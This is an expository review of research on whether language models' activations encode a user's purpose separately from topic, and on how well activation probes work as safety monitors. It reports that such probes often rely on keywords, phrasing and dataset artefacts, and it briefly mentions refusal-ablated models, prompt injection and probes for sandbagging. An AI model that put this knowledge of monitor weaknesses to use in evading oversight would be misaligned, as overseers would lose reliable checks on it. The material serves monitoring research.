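# Whether Language Models Represent User Intent Separately from Subject Matter

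## What it means to represent purpose apart from topic

A request to a language model has a subject and a purpose, and the two can vary independently. Suppose two people upload the same malware sample. One is investigating a break-in with the victim company's authorisation and asks the model to explain what the program does when it runs. The other asks the model to adapt the program to attack a company without its permission. The two requests share much of their technical vocabulary, but the model should help the investigator and refuse the attacker. In *The Entanglement Wall*, a study of safety filters that read a model's internal states, Schwarz (2026) uses a case like this to distinguish recognising dangerous material from recognising what someone wants done with it.

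While a model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers want to know whether these activations encode the purpose of a request separately from its topic. This matters for monitoring because a monitor that has learned only to recognise malware as a topic will stop a malware investigator as readily as an attacker.

### Four things called "intent"

Papers in this area use the word "intent" for at least four things, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

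The communicative purpose of a message is what its sender is doing by sending it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who distinguished what a speaker means from what the words literally mean. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, gives the example of someone who shows the model a birdhouse they have built. They may want recognition for the accomplishment or criticism of it. Neither purpose involves harm, and the message can end with the same words in both cases.

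The requested action is what the text asks the model to do, such as explaining a program or adapting it. Schwarz labels his test requests by requested action and states that the labels do not cover intent the user does not express. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test prompts for assistants, has separate labels for harm domain (such as fraud or cyber compromise), task type (such as explanation, planning or troubleshooting) and intent (benign, malicious or open to both readings). A benign request and a malicious one can therefore share both a subject and a type of task.

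A user may also have an unstated purpose beyond the requested action, which is what they plan to do with the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that seek the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the prompt that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. The material is common in fireworks, and neither wording establishes the user's actual purpose, but the model's behaviour followed the purpose that the wording implied.

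Finally, a harmfulness label is a verdict that a dataset or a policy attaches to a request. Many papers treat it as a measure of intent. *SafeDepth* (2026) trains classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and presents their success as evidence that "harmful intent" is readable inside the model. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) likewise describes harmful intent as a signal that emerges gradually from layer to layer, based on prompts that a dataset marks as harmful or benign. These labels correlate with what users want, so the results carry some information about purpose. But the labels also correlate with subject matter, vocabulary and the source of each prompt, and they don't separate purpose from these other factors. Yuan and colleagues, who assign their intent labels from the prompt alone, acknowledge that such judgements can be "relatively subjective" and that their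 own classifier sometimes marks ambiguous prompts as malicious.

Some studies define intent in a way that makes it depend entirely on topic. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field study of a chat platform, clusters users' messages by topic, has a language model describe each cluster, and gives every message in a cluster the same intent label. This may be adequate for studying how people use a service, but it cannot show whether a model distinguishes purpose from topic, because two messages in the same topic cluster can never have different intent labels.

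### What the verdict depends on

Schwarz sets out the relation between these things in one line:

H = h(T, I, C)

Here T is the text of the request, I is the intent behind it, and C is the context of use, which includes the user's role, authorisation and target. H is the resulting verdict, harmful or harmless. Schwarz offers the relation to distinguish these terms. He does not estimate the function h or assume that the effects of text, intent and context are separate and add up.

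The relation limits what any method that looks inside a model can find. An investigator might send the request "List the servers this program contacts" in order to block those servers, while a criminal might send the same sentence in order to take them over. T is the same in both cases, but I and C differ, so H should differ too. If the model receives nothing else, it computes the same activations for both people, and no method of reading those activations can tell the two apart. Activations can hold only the evidence about intent and context that the text supplies. This limit matters most when someone spreads a task over several innocent-looking requests. A statement such as "I am authorised to do this" is part of that evidence, but it may be false. Researchers can therefore test only whether a model encodes purpose as far as the text reveals it, and whether it does so separately from topic.

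### How researchers read and change activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer, for the token at position i, as two additions:

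x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the current token and the ones before it. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then transforms each token's vector separately. Attention therefore lets the activation at the last word of a request carry information about how the request began.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's activations as input and predicts a label. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples while keeping the language model frozen. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a translation system: if a probe can predict from the first layer's activations whether the input was English or French, those activations carry information about the input's language. Researchers usually keep probes small because a large classifier might compute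 something that the language model never had in usable form.

One of the simplest probes uses the difference between two averages. Let z(x) be the activation for request x, let m₁ be the average activation over the harmful training requests and m₀ the average over the harmless ones. Then

v = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖  and  s(x) = v · z(x)

The vector v points from the harmless average to the harmful average in activation space. The score s(x) measures how far a request x lies along v. The researcher picks a threshold and flags every request that scores above it.

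The true-positive rate is the share of harmful requests that the probe flags at a given threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A monitor has to use a particular threshold, so a high AUROC does not guarantee that a usable threshold exists.

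Steering changes activations instead of reading them. The researcher adds a direction to the residual stream while the model writes its answer, and looks at how the answer changes. Ablation removes an activation's component along that direction. Arditi and colleagues used both to identify a refusal direction. Ablating it stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

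Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not need someone to choose labels in advance. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions and most of the weights are zero. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers often label it after looking at the texts that activate it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if every malware text in the data is also an attack, a single feature for "malware attack" reconstructs the activations as well as one feature for the subject and another for the purpose.

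### Four tests of separate representation

In machine learning, "representation" often means any internal state of a network, but philosophers who study these systems ask for more. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that activations represent a property when they carry information about it, when the system uses that information to perform its task, and when they could in principle misrepresent it. Yetman drops the requirement about error and requires that the information be available to the system and help cause robust behaviour concerning the property. In his example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink because the traveller's use of the map does not depend on that information.

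For purpose to count as represented apart from topic, four things should hold.

A model represents purpose apart from topic only if its activations carry information about purpose beyond what the topic provides. Topic is already a partial guide to purpose, because people ask for harmful help with malware more often than with cooking. Testing for the additional information requires prompts that share a topic but differ in purpose. Uppaal and colleagues point out that without this matching, malicious prompts may be more technical or more specific than benign ones, and a model that reacts to those differences will look as if it reacts to intent. Each of their 115 prompt sets therefore contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version.

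**The readout transfers to new topics.** A probe that separates analysing malware from deploying it may have learned something specific to malware. If the model represents purpose more generally, a probe trained on malware and fraud should also work on requests about poisons or private data. Yetman describes how a comparable claim about truth failed. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of a LLaMA model to tell true statements from false ones. Accuracy collapsed on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in the training data but not after a small grammatical change. Transfer is a matter of degree, and a model might encode purpose in one way for computer security and in another for chemistry. Poor transfer is therefore evidence against a single shared signal, but it doesn't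 rule out separate signals for different topics.

**The readout beats a lexical baseline.** A lexical baseline is a classifier that sees only words or characters. Activations preserve much information about the words in a text, so a probe may only be detecting words such as "deploy" or "authorised". *False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that a probe that captures what makes a request harmful should clearly outperform a simple model that counts short word sequences. The comparison is fair only if both classifiers are tested on the same held-out material. Kwon, for example, tests each on phrasings that were absent from its training data. If the two tie, the activations may still hold information beyond words, but the test cannot show whether they do, because it can be passed on words alone.

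**Intervening on it changes behaviour as a change of purpose would.** Suppose a researcher adds a candidate purpose direction to the activations for the investigator's request. If the direction represents purpose, the model should respond as it would to the attacker's request about the same program, and the response should still be about malware. A refusal alone would be weak evidence, because a direction for refusal or for danger in general would also produce one. Harding suggests checking whether, after an intervention on one property, a probe for another property still makes roughly the same predictions. If a topic probe's predictions changed substantially here, that would suggest the direction represented topic as well as purpose.

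Research on a small model trained on the board game Othello gives an example of a successful test. Yetman recounts how Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to read from the activations whether each square was empty, "mine" or "yours". When they added a vector that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Purpose is harder to test because there are no rules for how an answer should change with its reader's aims, as there are for which Othello moves are legal. A null result is also hard to interpret because, as Yetman notes, a network may have several independent causes of the same behaviour, and removing one can leave the output unchanged.

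### A two-by-two example

The simplest case that shows why the tests are needed combines two topics, malware and cooking, with two kinds of purpose, harmful and legitimate, to give four kinds of request. Harmful cooking requests are rare, but one example is asking how to hide an ingredient from a guest who is allergic to it.

Suppose a training set contains only harmful malware requests and legitimate cooking requests. A classifier that uses only topic, and flags anything about malware, scores 100 per cent on this set and on any new data of the same make-up. On data with equal numbers of all four kinds, it flags every legitimate malware request and passes every harmful cooking request. Its true-positive and false-positive rates are both one half, and its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance.

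The same thing can happen even when a model encodes purpose well. For example, activations might have just two dimensions, one for topic and one for purpose. Malware requests are at +3 on the topic axis and cooking requests at −3. Harmful requests are at +1 on the purpose axis and legitimate ones at −1. Trained on the lopsided data, the mean-difference probe finds a harmful average of (3, 1) and a harmless average of (−3, −1), so its direction runs along (3, 1), which is mostly topic with a little purpose. The table gives the resulting scores without dividing by the vector's length, since the division would change neither their order nor their sign.

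| Request | In the lopsided training set? | Score after lopsided training | Score after training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, malware | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| Legitimate, malware | No | 8 | −1 |
| Harmful, cooking | No | −8 | 1 |
| Legitimate, cooking | Yes | −10 | −1 |

With the threshold at zero, halfway between the two training groups, the lopsided probe makes the same mistakes as the pure topic classifier. Its ranking is somewhat better. Within each topic, the harmful request scores higher than the legitimate one, and the AUROC over the four kinds is 0.75. A probe can thus rank requests well within a topic while its threshold blocks nearly everyone who asks about that topic. Schwarz also found this combination in real models. Training on all four kinds in equal numbers removes the problem, because topic then averages out of both groups and the probe's direction lies along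 the purpose axis alone.

### What a probe learned and what the model encodes

Only the probe changed in the example, while the activations stayed the same. A probe's failure on legitimate malware requests therefore primarily reflects the probe and its training data.

Image recognition offers a real example of the same structure. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They trained one network only on images in which the background matched the bird, so two of the four combinations were missing. The network got 38.4 per cent right on the combination it handled worst. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94 per cent, close to the 94.7 per cent of a network trained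 on balanced data. It had learned features for the birds, but its final layer relied on the background. Retraining only that layer, on a small set of images in which bird and background were unrelated, corrected most of this kind of error. Sometimes, however, the information is missing or degraded. The Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on a large general collection of photographs. In a harder experiment without pretraining, where a simple cue predicted the label perfectly and the real feature was much more complex, the complex feature could not be reliably recovered.

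A simple probe's success is good evidence that the information is present, but its failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent. Yetman compares probing to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but an adult may also succeed where a child gets lost. Schwarz found such a failure when probes trained on broader data and then applied to matched requests missed a distinction that probes trained directly on those requests recovered.

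A probe's success also needs careful interpretation. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024), in *Topic Aware Probing*, studied two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and found that their middle layers encode both topic and other kinds of information. Yet the models' ability to tell an idiomatic phrase from a literal one rested mainly on topic. A probe could therefore identify idioms largely from topic, and a probe for purpose could succeed in the same way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, note that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations. They caution that researchers must still ask what they can conclude from its presence.

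To argue that a model does not encode purpose, a researcher would need to train several kinds of probe on all four combinations of topic and purpose and test them at many layers and token positions. Every probe would have to fail to detect purpose at every layer and position tested.

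## Probes trained on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless requests

The most common experiment uses two existing lists of requests. One is a list of harmful requests, such as AdvBench, which has 520 direct instructions to do something dangerous or illegal. The other is a list of harmless requests, such as Alpaca, which has everyday instructions like "Give three tips for staying healthy". Probes trained to tell the two lists apart nearly always succeed. Researchers disagree about what these probes have learned, because the lists differ in subject, wording and format as well as in harm.

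### Near-perfect separation from 200 examples

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, ran this experiment on 12 small models, with three variants from each of four families. The base variant was trained only to predict text. The instruction-tuned variant was also trained to follow instructions and refuse some of them. To make the third variant, other developers removed the refusal direction from the weights of an instruction-tuned model.

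For each model he fitted a direction to the activations for 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests, and used another 50 of each to choose the layer. One version of the direction was the difference between the two averages. A second version started from that difference and adjusted it to maximise

U(v) = (1 / n₁n₀) Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(v · (zᵢ − zⱼ))

Here zᵢ runs over the n₁ harmful activations, zⱼ runs over the n₀ harmless ones, and σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Each term is close to 1 when the harmful request scores well above the harmless one and close to 0 when it scores well below. U is therefore a smooth approximation to AUROC.

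The adjusted directions reached a mean AUROC of 0.982, and the lowest score among the 12 models was 0.970. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless requests, they caught 79.7% of harmful ones on average. The plain difference of averages had almost the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 70.6%. Even at the higher detection rate, if 100 out of 10,000 requests were harmful, more than half of a monitor's flags would be mistaken, because it would flag about 80 of the harmful requests and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

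Removing the refusal direction from the instruction-tuned models changed the probes' AUROC by at most 0.003, so the probes were not simply detecting that a model was about to refuse. Probes on the base variants also did about as well as the others, so the signal does not depend on safety training. This would be expected if much of the signal were subject matter and style, which any model has to track to predict text.

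The two lists also had a trivial difference in punctuation. Every AdvBench request ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca request did, so a classifier that checked only the final punctuation mark scored above 0.99 on the raw text. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything, but other differences remained, including prompt length. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, found that token count alone separates AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.688.

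The directions did transfer to requests that Llorente-Saguer had not used to fit them. They separated the harmful requests in HarmBench and JailbreakBench from the harmless ones in Alpaca with AUROCs of 0.961 and 0.962. The AUROCs rose to 0.979 and 0.975 when the harmless requests came from XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts contain alarming words. A direction that captured only some quirk of AdvBench would not have done this. But he did not use XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, which were written to resemble the safe ones. The harmful and harmless requests in his tests always came from different sources, which may differ in style.

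Results also vary with the collection. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes on LLaMA-3.1-8B and reported F1 scores of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct.

### Two directions 73 degrees apart

Despite results like these, Llorente-Saguer's own measurements count against the idea that the model has a single "intent feature", one internal variable for harmful purpose that the probe located.

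A model produces an activation vector for every token in a request, so a researcher has to choose how to reduce them to one. Max-pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate across all the tokens. Another method uses only the activation at the last token of the formatted prompt, which is where Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer applied both methods to the same layer of four instruction-tuned models. The two resulting directions were about 73° apart on average, while his harm directions averaged 88° from a random direction.

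He then deleted the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new probes. The AUROC changed by at most 0.02 under max-pooling but fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 under last-token reading. Each method's direction therefore mattered a lot for its own readings and hardly at all for the other's.

The two directions nevertheless worked on each other's data, with AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.996. A formula in Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, shows why this is surprising. Suppose the harmful and harmless activations form two round clouds of equal size. The distance between the clouds, in units of their spread, is

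d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Reading the clouds along a direction that is an angle θ away from the best one multiplies d′ by cos θ. If the best direction gives an AUROC of 0.99, a direction 73° away should give only about 0.75. The measured values were far higher, so the clouds cannot be round. They must be much narrower along some directions than along others, and this lets quite different directions separate the same two collections. A direction that separates them need not be one that the model uses.

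Llorente-Saguer reaches the same view, writing that probing finds "a protocol-specific direction rather than a unique computational feature". He leaves open whether his two directions reflect one feature or two. Part of the angle between them may also come from max-pooling, which combines values from different tokens into a vector that may never occur as an activation at any single position.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm. The probes' directions lay in a low-dimensional space with one dominant direction, and steering along it reduced harmful output. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post about the OLMo language model, reports that the directions for different harms share a structured region but do not converge on a single line. Both results are consistent with models representing harm through a common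 component plus others specific to particular harms. Because kinds of harm partly follow subject matter, however, neither result shows whether the common component represents the user's purpose.

### Failure on unfamiliar collections

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues challenged the whole approach. They trained probes on the last layer of seven models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. As in earlier work, accuracy was above 98% when the test requests came from the same collections as the training requests.

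They then trained probes to separate Alpaca from a harmful collection, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on unseen collections. The best probe identified 43.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. The worst, trained on Gemma-3-27B with ForbiddenQuestions, missed every request in HarmBench. Accuracy on Dolly, an unseen harmless collection, was between 79% and 95%. The probes were therefore classifying most unfamiliar requests as harmless, whatever the requests asked for, rather than guessing at random.

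These results do not necessarily contradict Llorente-Saguer's successful transfer to HarmBench, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted correct answers at a fixed threshold. If all the scores in a new collection are lower, a probe can miss nearly every harmful request while still ranking most of them above the harmless ones. The studies also used different training data. Llorente-Saguer trained on AdvBench, whose harmful requests are instructions, like Alpaca's harmless ones. A probe trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca may learn to tell questions from instructions, and it would then classify AdvBench's instructions as harmless. This could explain why the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions performed worst, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

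A shifted threshold is unlikely to be the whole problem, because classifiers also rank examples less accurately on unfamiliar datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested classifiers on whole datasets held out from a collection of 18 and found lower AUROCs than on familiar data.

### How much words and phrasing explain

Wang and colleagues then ran three studies to find out what their probes had learned. In the first, they trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often words or short word sequences occur in each class. These reached accuracies between 84% and 100% on familiar data, mostly above 95%, so the problem the probes were solving hardly requires a language model. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, found similar results for other safety labels. A classifier using only weighted counts of words and word pairs reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on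 toxicity and jailbreak data. Word counts were less adequate for sentiment, where activations outperformed them by 13 points.

Such a tie does not reveal what the probes rely on, so the second study kept the form of harmful requests and changed their content. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace dangerous terms with innocent ones while preserving grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe that had learned to detect harm should have classified these rewrites as harmless. Across three models, four harmful collections and two harmless ones, the probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewrites that way.

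In the first part of the third study, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites, keeping their meaning but changing their sentence structure. The false alarms largely disappeared. The table gives the results for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection.

| Model | Harmful collection | Accuracy on original data | Harmless rewrites flagged | Flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
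| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

In the second part, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of vocabulary by running the probes on XSTest's safe prompts, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological and similar hazards, uses a comparable test with harmless prompts that contain several biology terms.

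The studies make a strong case that these probes relied on phrasing and alarming words. They are less conclusive about the models, because none of the probes was trained on harmless requests written in AdvBench's style. A language model might also process some of the rewrites partly as misspellings of the harmful originals. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for replacements that sounded or looked like the originals, and their example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". They also paraphrased only the harmless rewrites, so the recovery could partly reflect these probes' tendency to classify anything unfamiliar as harmless.

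A comparison between layers supports their reading of the probes. On familiar data, probes on the first layer reached 94% to 98% accuracy, even though that layer has done little to combine words into meanings, so its probes must rely largely on the words themselves. Probes on the middle and last layers did slightly better on familiar data, but probes on every layer failed badly on unseen collections.

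### Asking the model to classify the request

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether each request was safe. The models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, including the collections on which the probes had failed. The researchers concluded that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use that understanding. The claim that the models understand harmfulness goes somewhat beyond the test, because the vocabulary in these collections makes the answer easy. The result does show that the models could apply one standard across several collections without training on any of them for this task.

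If a model does better when asked for a verdict, a probe might also do better when it reads the activations produced by that question. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this on 13 benchmarks and three models. After the user's request, they added a short instruction telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activation at the end of this instruction, before the model wrote anything. They always tested the probe on a dataset it had not been trained on.

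The instruction raised the mean AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B. The gain on Qwen3.5-9B, whose scores were already high, was only 0.6 points. A control instruction that asked for the labels "A" and "B" without saying what they meant added almost as much, with gains of 3.6 points on Llama and 2.7 on Gemma. An instruction to read the message carefully did not help on Llama and added 0.6 points on Gemma.

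Most of the gain cannot come from naming malice as the criterion, since the control, which used meaningless labels, gave nearly the same benefit. On Gemma, David and Fomin found that each dataset had its own direction for malicious requests and that the instruction brought these directions closer together. A probe trained on some sources and tested on another improved from 0.74 to 0.93. Asking for a classification therefore seems to make the activations more uniform across datasets. David and Fomin say they do not claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself.

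### Deleting the words that give the answer away

*The Illusion of Intent*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that probes for malicious intent are sophisticated keyword counters. In the paper's tests, removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models.

An AUROC of 0.10 is far below chance, which means that the ranking has reversed. Changing the sign of every score would give 0.90, so the activations must still separate the two groups very well after the deletion, but in the opposite direction. Suppose, for example, that alarming words add 5 to a harmful prompt's score, the rest of the prompt subtracts 1, and harmless prompts score 0. Harmful prompts then score 4 and rank first, but deleting the alarming words lowers their score to −1, so they rank last.

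The collapse is thus good evidence that the probe's direction depended on particular words, but it is not evidence that the activations lack information about intent. Deleting a word may also remove the harmful intent. Without "bomb", "How to make a bomb" no longer asks for anything harmful, so even a perfect probe should stop flagging it. Deleting textual evidence had a milder effect in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, where the AUROC of probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) fell by 8 to 38 points.

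*The Illusion of Intent* also proposes a remedy called contrastive intent probing, which trains the probe on pairs of benign and malicious prompts that share vocabulary, so that individual words no longer predict the label. In what the paper calls a preliminary pilot, this made probes substantially more robust on such pairs. A pilot can show that the idea is workable, but not how far the improvement extends to other topics or to prompts written to evade the probe.

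Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested a similar idea more fully on the related problem of detecting prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in a document or web page that an AI agent reads while working. In the standard evaluation, text lengths and position in the conversation were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. They added harmless counterparts to the training data, such as the same conversation without the injection. Across six models, the false alarm rate fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on injection-free conversations, and from 92–98% to 3–16% on harmless text formatted like an injection. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

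Only the training data changed, so the result supports the diagnosis that the data caused much of the problem. The same data also improved a filter that saw only the text, so the result does not show that the retrained probes found information in the activations beyond what the text contains. In applications absent from training, false alarms stayed low, but detection varied with the model and with how the researchers set the threshold.

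### Probes compared with text-only classifiers

Tsatsos measured how much better probes on a model's activations separate safe from unsafe prompts than classifiers that use only the text. He used XSTest, which matches safe prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with unsafe ones such as "How can I kill a person?" He grouped the prompts by type and tested each probe on a type left out of its training data. Probes on four base models reached AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931, while the best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. On this test, the activations clearly contained useful information that simple counts of the text did not capture.

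The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on a second test set, OR-Bench. It contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation process classified as safe, and 655 that it classified as toxic. The same probes had AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier, and the margin on the weakest model was 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. With Alpaca as the harmless set, their AUROCs were 0.944 to 0.998, so a researcher who used only Alpaca for harmless prompts would have concluded that the probes detect harmful requests very well.

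Thresholds transferred even less well than rankings. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. He concludes that the probes "only partly" read beyond the words.

His main question was whether a probe trained on a base model still works on models later built from it. He tested two successors of each base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on examples written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the AUROC of the unchanged probe on XSTest moved by only −0.011 to +0.027. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models. The transferred probes also kept their weaknesses, flagging 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the reasoning models.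 Stability across related models is useful to anyone who maintains a monitor, but it does not show that a probe distinguishes harm from the appearance of harm.

Balani and Panda reached a higher figure on XSTest in English, 0.997 with Qwen2.5-7B. They did not hold out whole types of prompt, so the training data could contain prompts very similar to those in the test, which probably explains part of the difference from Tsatsos. Their more informative result comes from applying the English-trained probe to nine other languages. The AUROC for separating AdvBench from Alpaca stayed at 0.977 or above in all of them. On XSTest it remained above 0.93 in six languages but fell to 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic, close to chance. The AdvBench and Alpaca test did not reveal this loss. Poor translation does not seem to fully explain it, since Telugu and Vietnamese had similar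 translation-quality scores and Vietnamese kept an AUROC of 0.981.

### Why harder collections still do not isolate purpose

XSTest prevents alarming words from being an easy cue, but its paired requests usually differ in subject matter. For example, killing a process and killing a person are different actions on different objects. A probe can separate them by representing the whole phrase rather than just its keywords, without encoding why the user is asking.

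The malware and cooking example lacks legitimate requests on dangerous topics. OR-Bench comes closer to including them because its harmless prompts also touch on sensitive subjects. The probes did much worse on OR-Bench, but its safe and toxic prompts are not matched by topic, and a moderation system assigned the labels. A low score could mean that the probe relied on topic, or that it classified borderline requests differently from the moderation system.

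A simple linear probe trained on a few examples from an ordinary collection can often use a model's activations to separate one mixture of topic, phrasing and harm from another. This doesn't show how much each of the three contributes, because they vary together in the data. On the matched requests of Schwarz, which hold the topic fixed, probes with nearly perfect scores on ordinary collections were far less accurate at ranking.

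## Pairs of requests on the same topic with different purposes

Researchers can better separate topic from harm by writing pairs of requests on the same topic, one asking for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. Schwarz built 450 such pairs to test whether probes trained on ordinary collections can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Building 450 pairs

Language models drafted the pairs under instructions to keep the topic and form of the requests similar while changing the requested action. Schwarz then reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. He counted a request as harmful if fulfilling it would "materially enable, facilitate, or carry out harm". Alarming vocabulary did not by itself make a request harmful, and neither did asking the model to analyse, translate or moderate harmful material. He has withheld the requests because some contain dangerous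 instructions. In an invented pair in the same style, one request might ask a model to write an email that tricks bank customers into revealing their passwords, and the other might ask it to review such an email and mark the warning signs.

The pairs form four separate cohorts of 70, 120, 217 and 43. The cohort of 70, with seven pairs in each of ten categories, is the primary test. He generated it separately and first reviewed it without knowing which request in each pair was meant to be harmful.

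After finalizing his labels, he had a GPT-5.6 model label each of the 900 requests separately, and it agreed with him on 94.2% of them. Excluding the pairs where the model contradicted him changed no AUROC by more than 0.023. The model judged that the two requests in a pair shared a topic in 93% of its assessments, but that they had a similar form in only 72%. The pairs therefore control for topic better than for phrasing.

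### Broad training, matched testing

The main experiment adapts Llorente-Saguer's method to five models. For each, Schwarz took the difference between the average activations for 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests. He used another 100 of each to choose the layer and to set a threshold that about 95% of harmful requests would exceed. He then applied the probe and its threshold unchanged to the pairs. For comparison, he tested the probe on a broad set of 320 other AdvBench requests and XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, were variants that other developers had modified to stop them refusing.

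| Model | AUROC, broad set | AUROC, 70 pairs | Harmful member outranks its partner | Harmful members caught | Harmless members blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 83% | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 93% | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 93% | 94% | 69% |

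The probes still caught nearly all the harmful requests, but they also blocked most of the legitimate ones. The broad test did not reveal this problem, since the same thresholds blocked at most 3 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. In every model, most of the legitimate requests in the pairs scored higher than most of XSTest's safe prompts. Results were similar on the other three cohorts, where AUROC was 0.165 to 0.344 lower than on the broad set and the thresholds blocked 47% to 100% of the harmless requests.

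Schwarz also trained three other kinds of probe on the same broad data (logistic regression, a support-vector machine and a small neural network), but none solved the problem. They made the opposite mistake, catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful members while blocking at most 21% of the harmless ones. Their AUROCs on the pairs ranged from 0.726 to 0.893, mostly somewhat better than those in the table.

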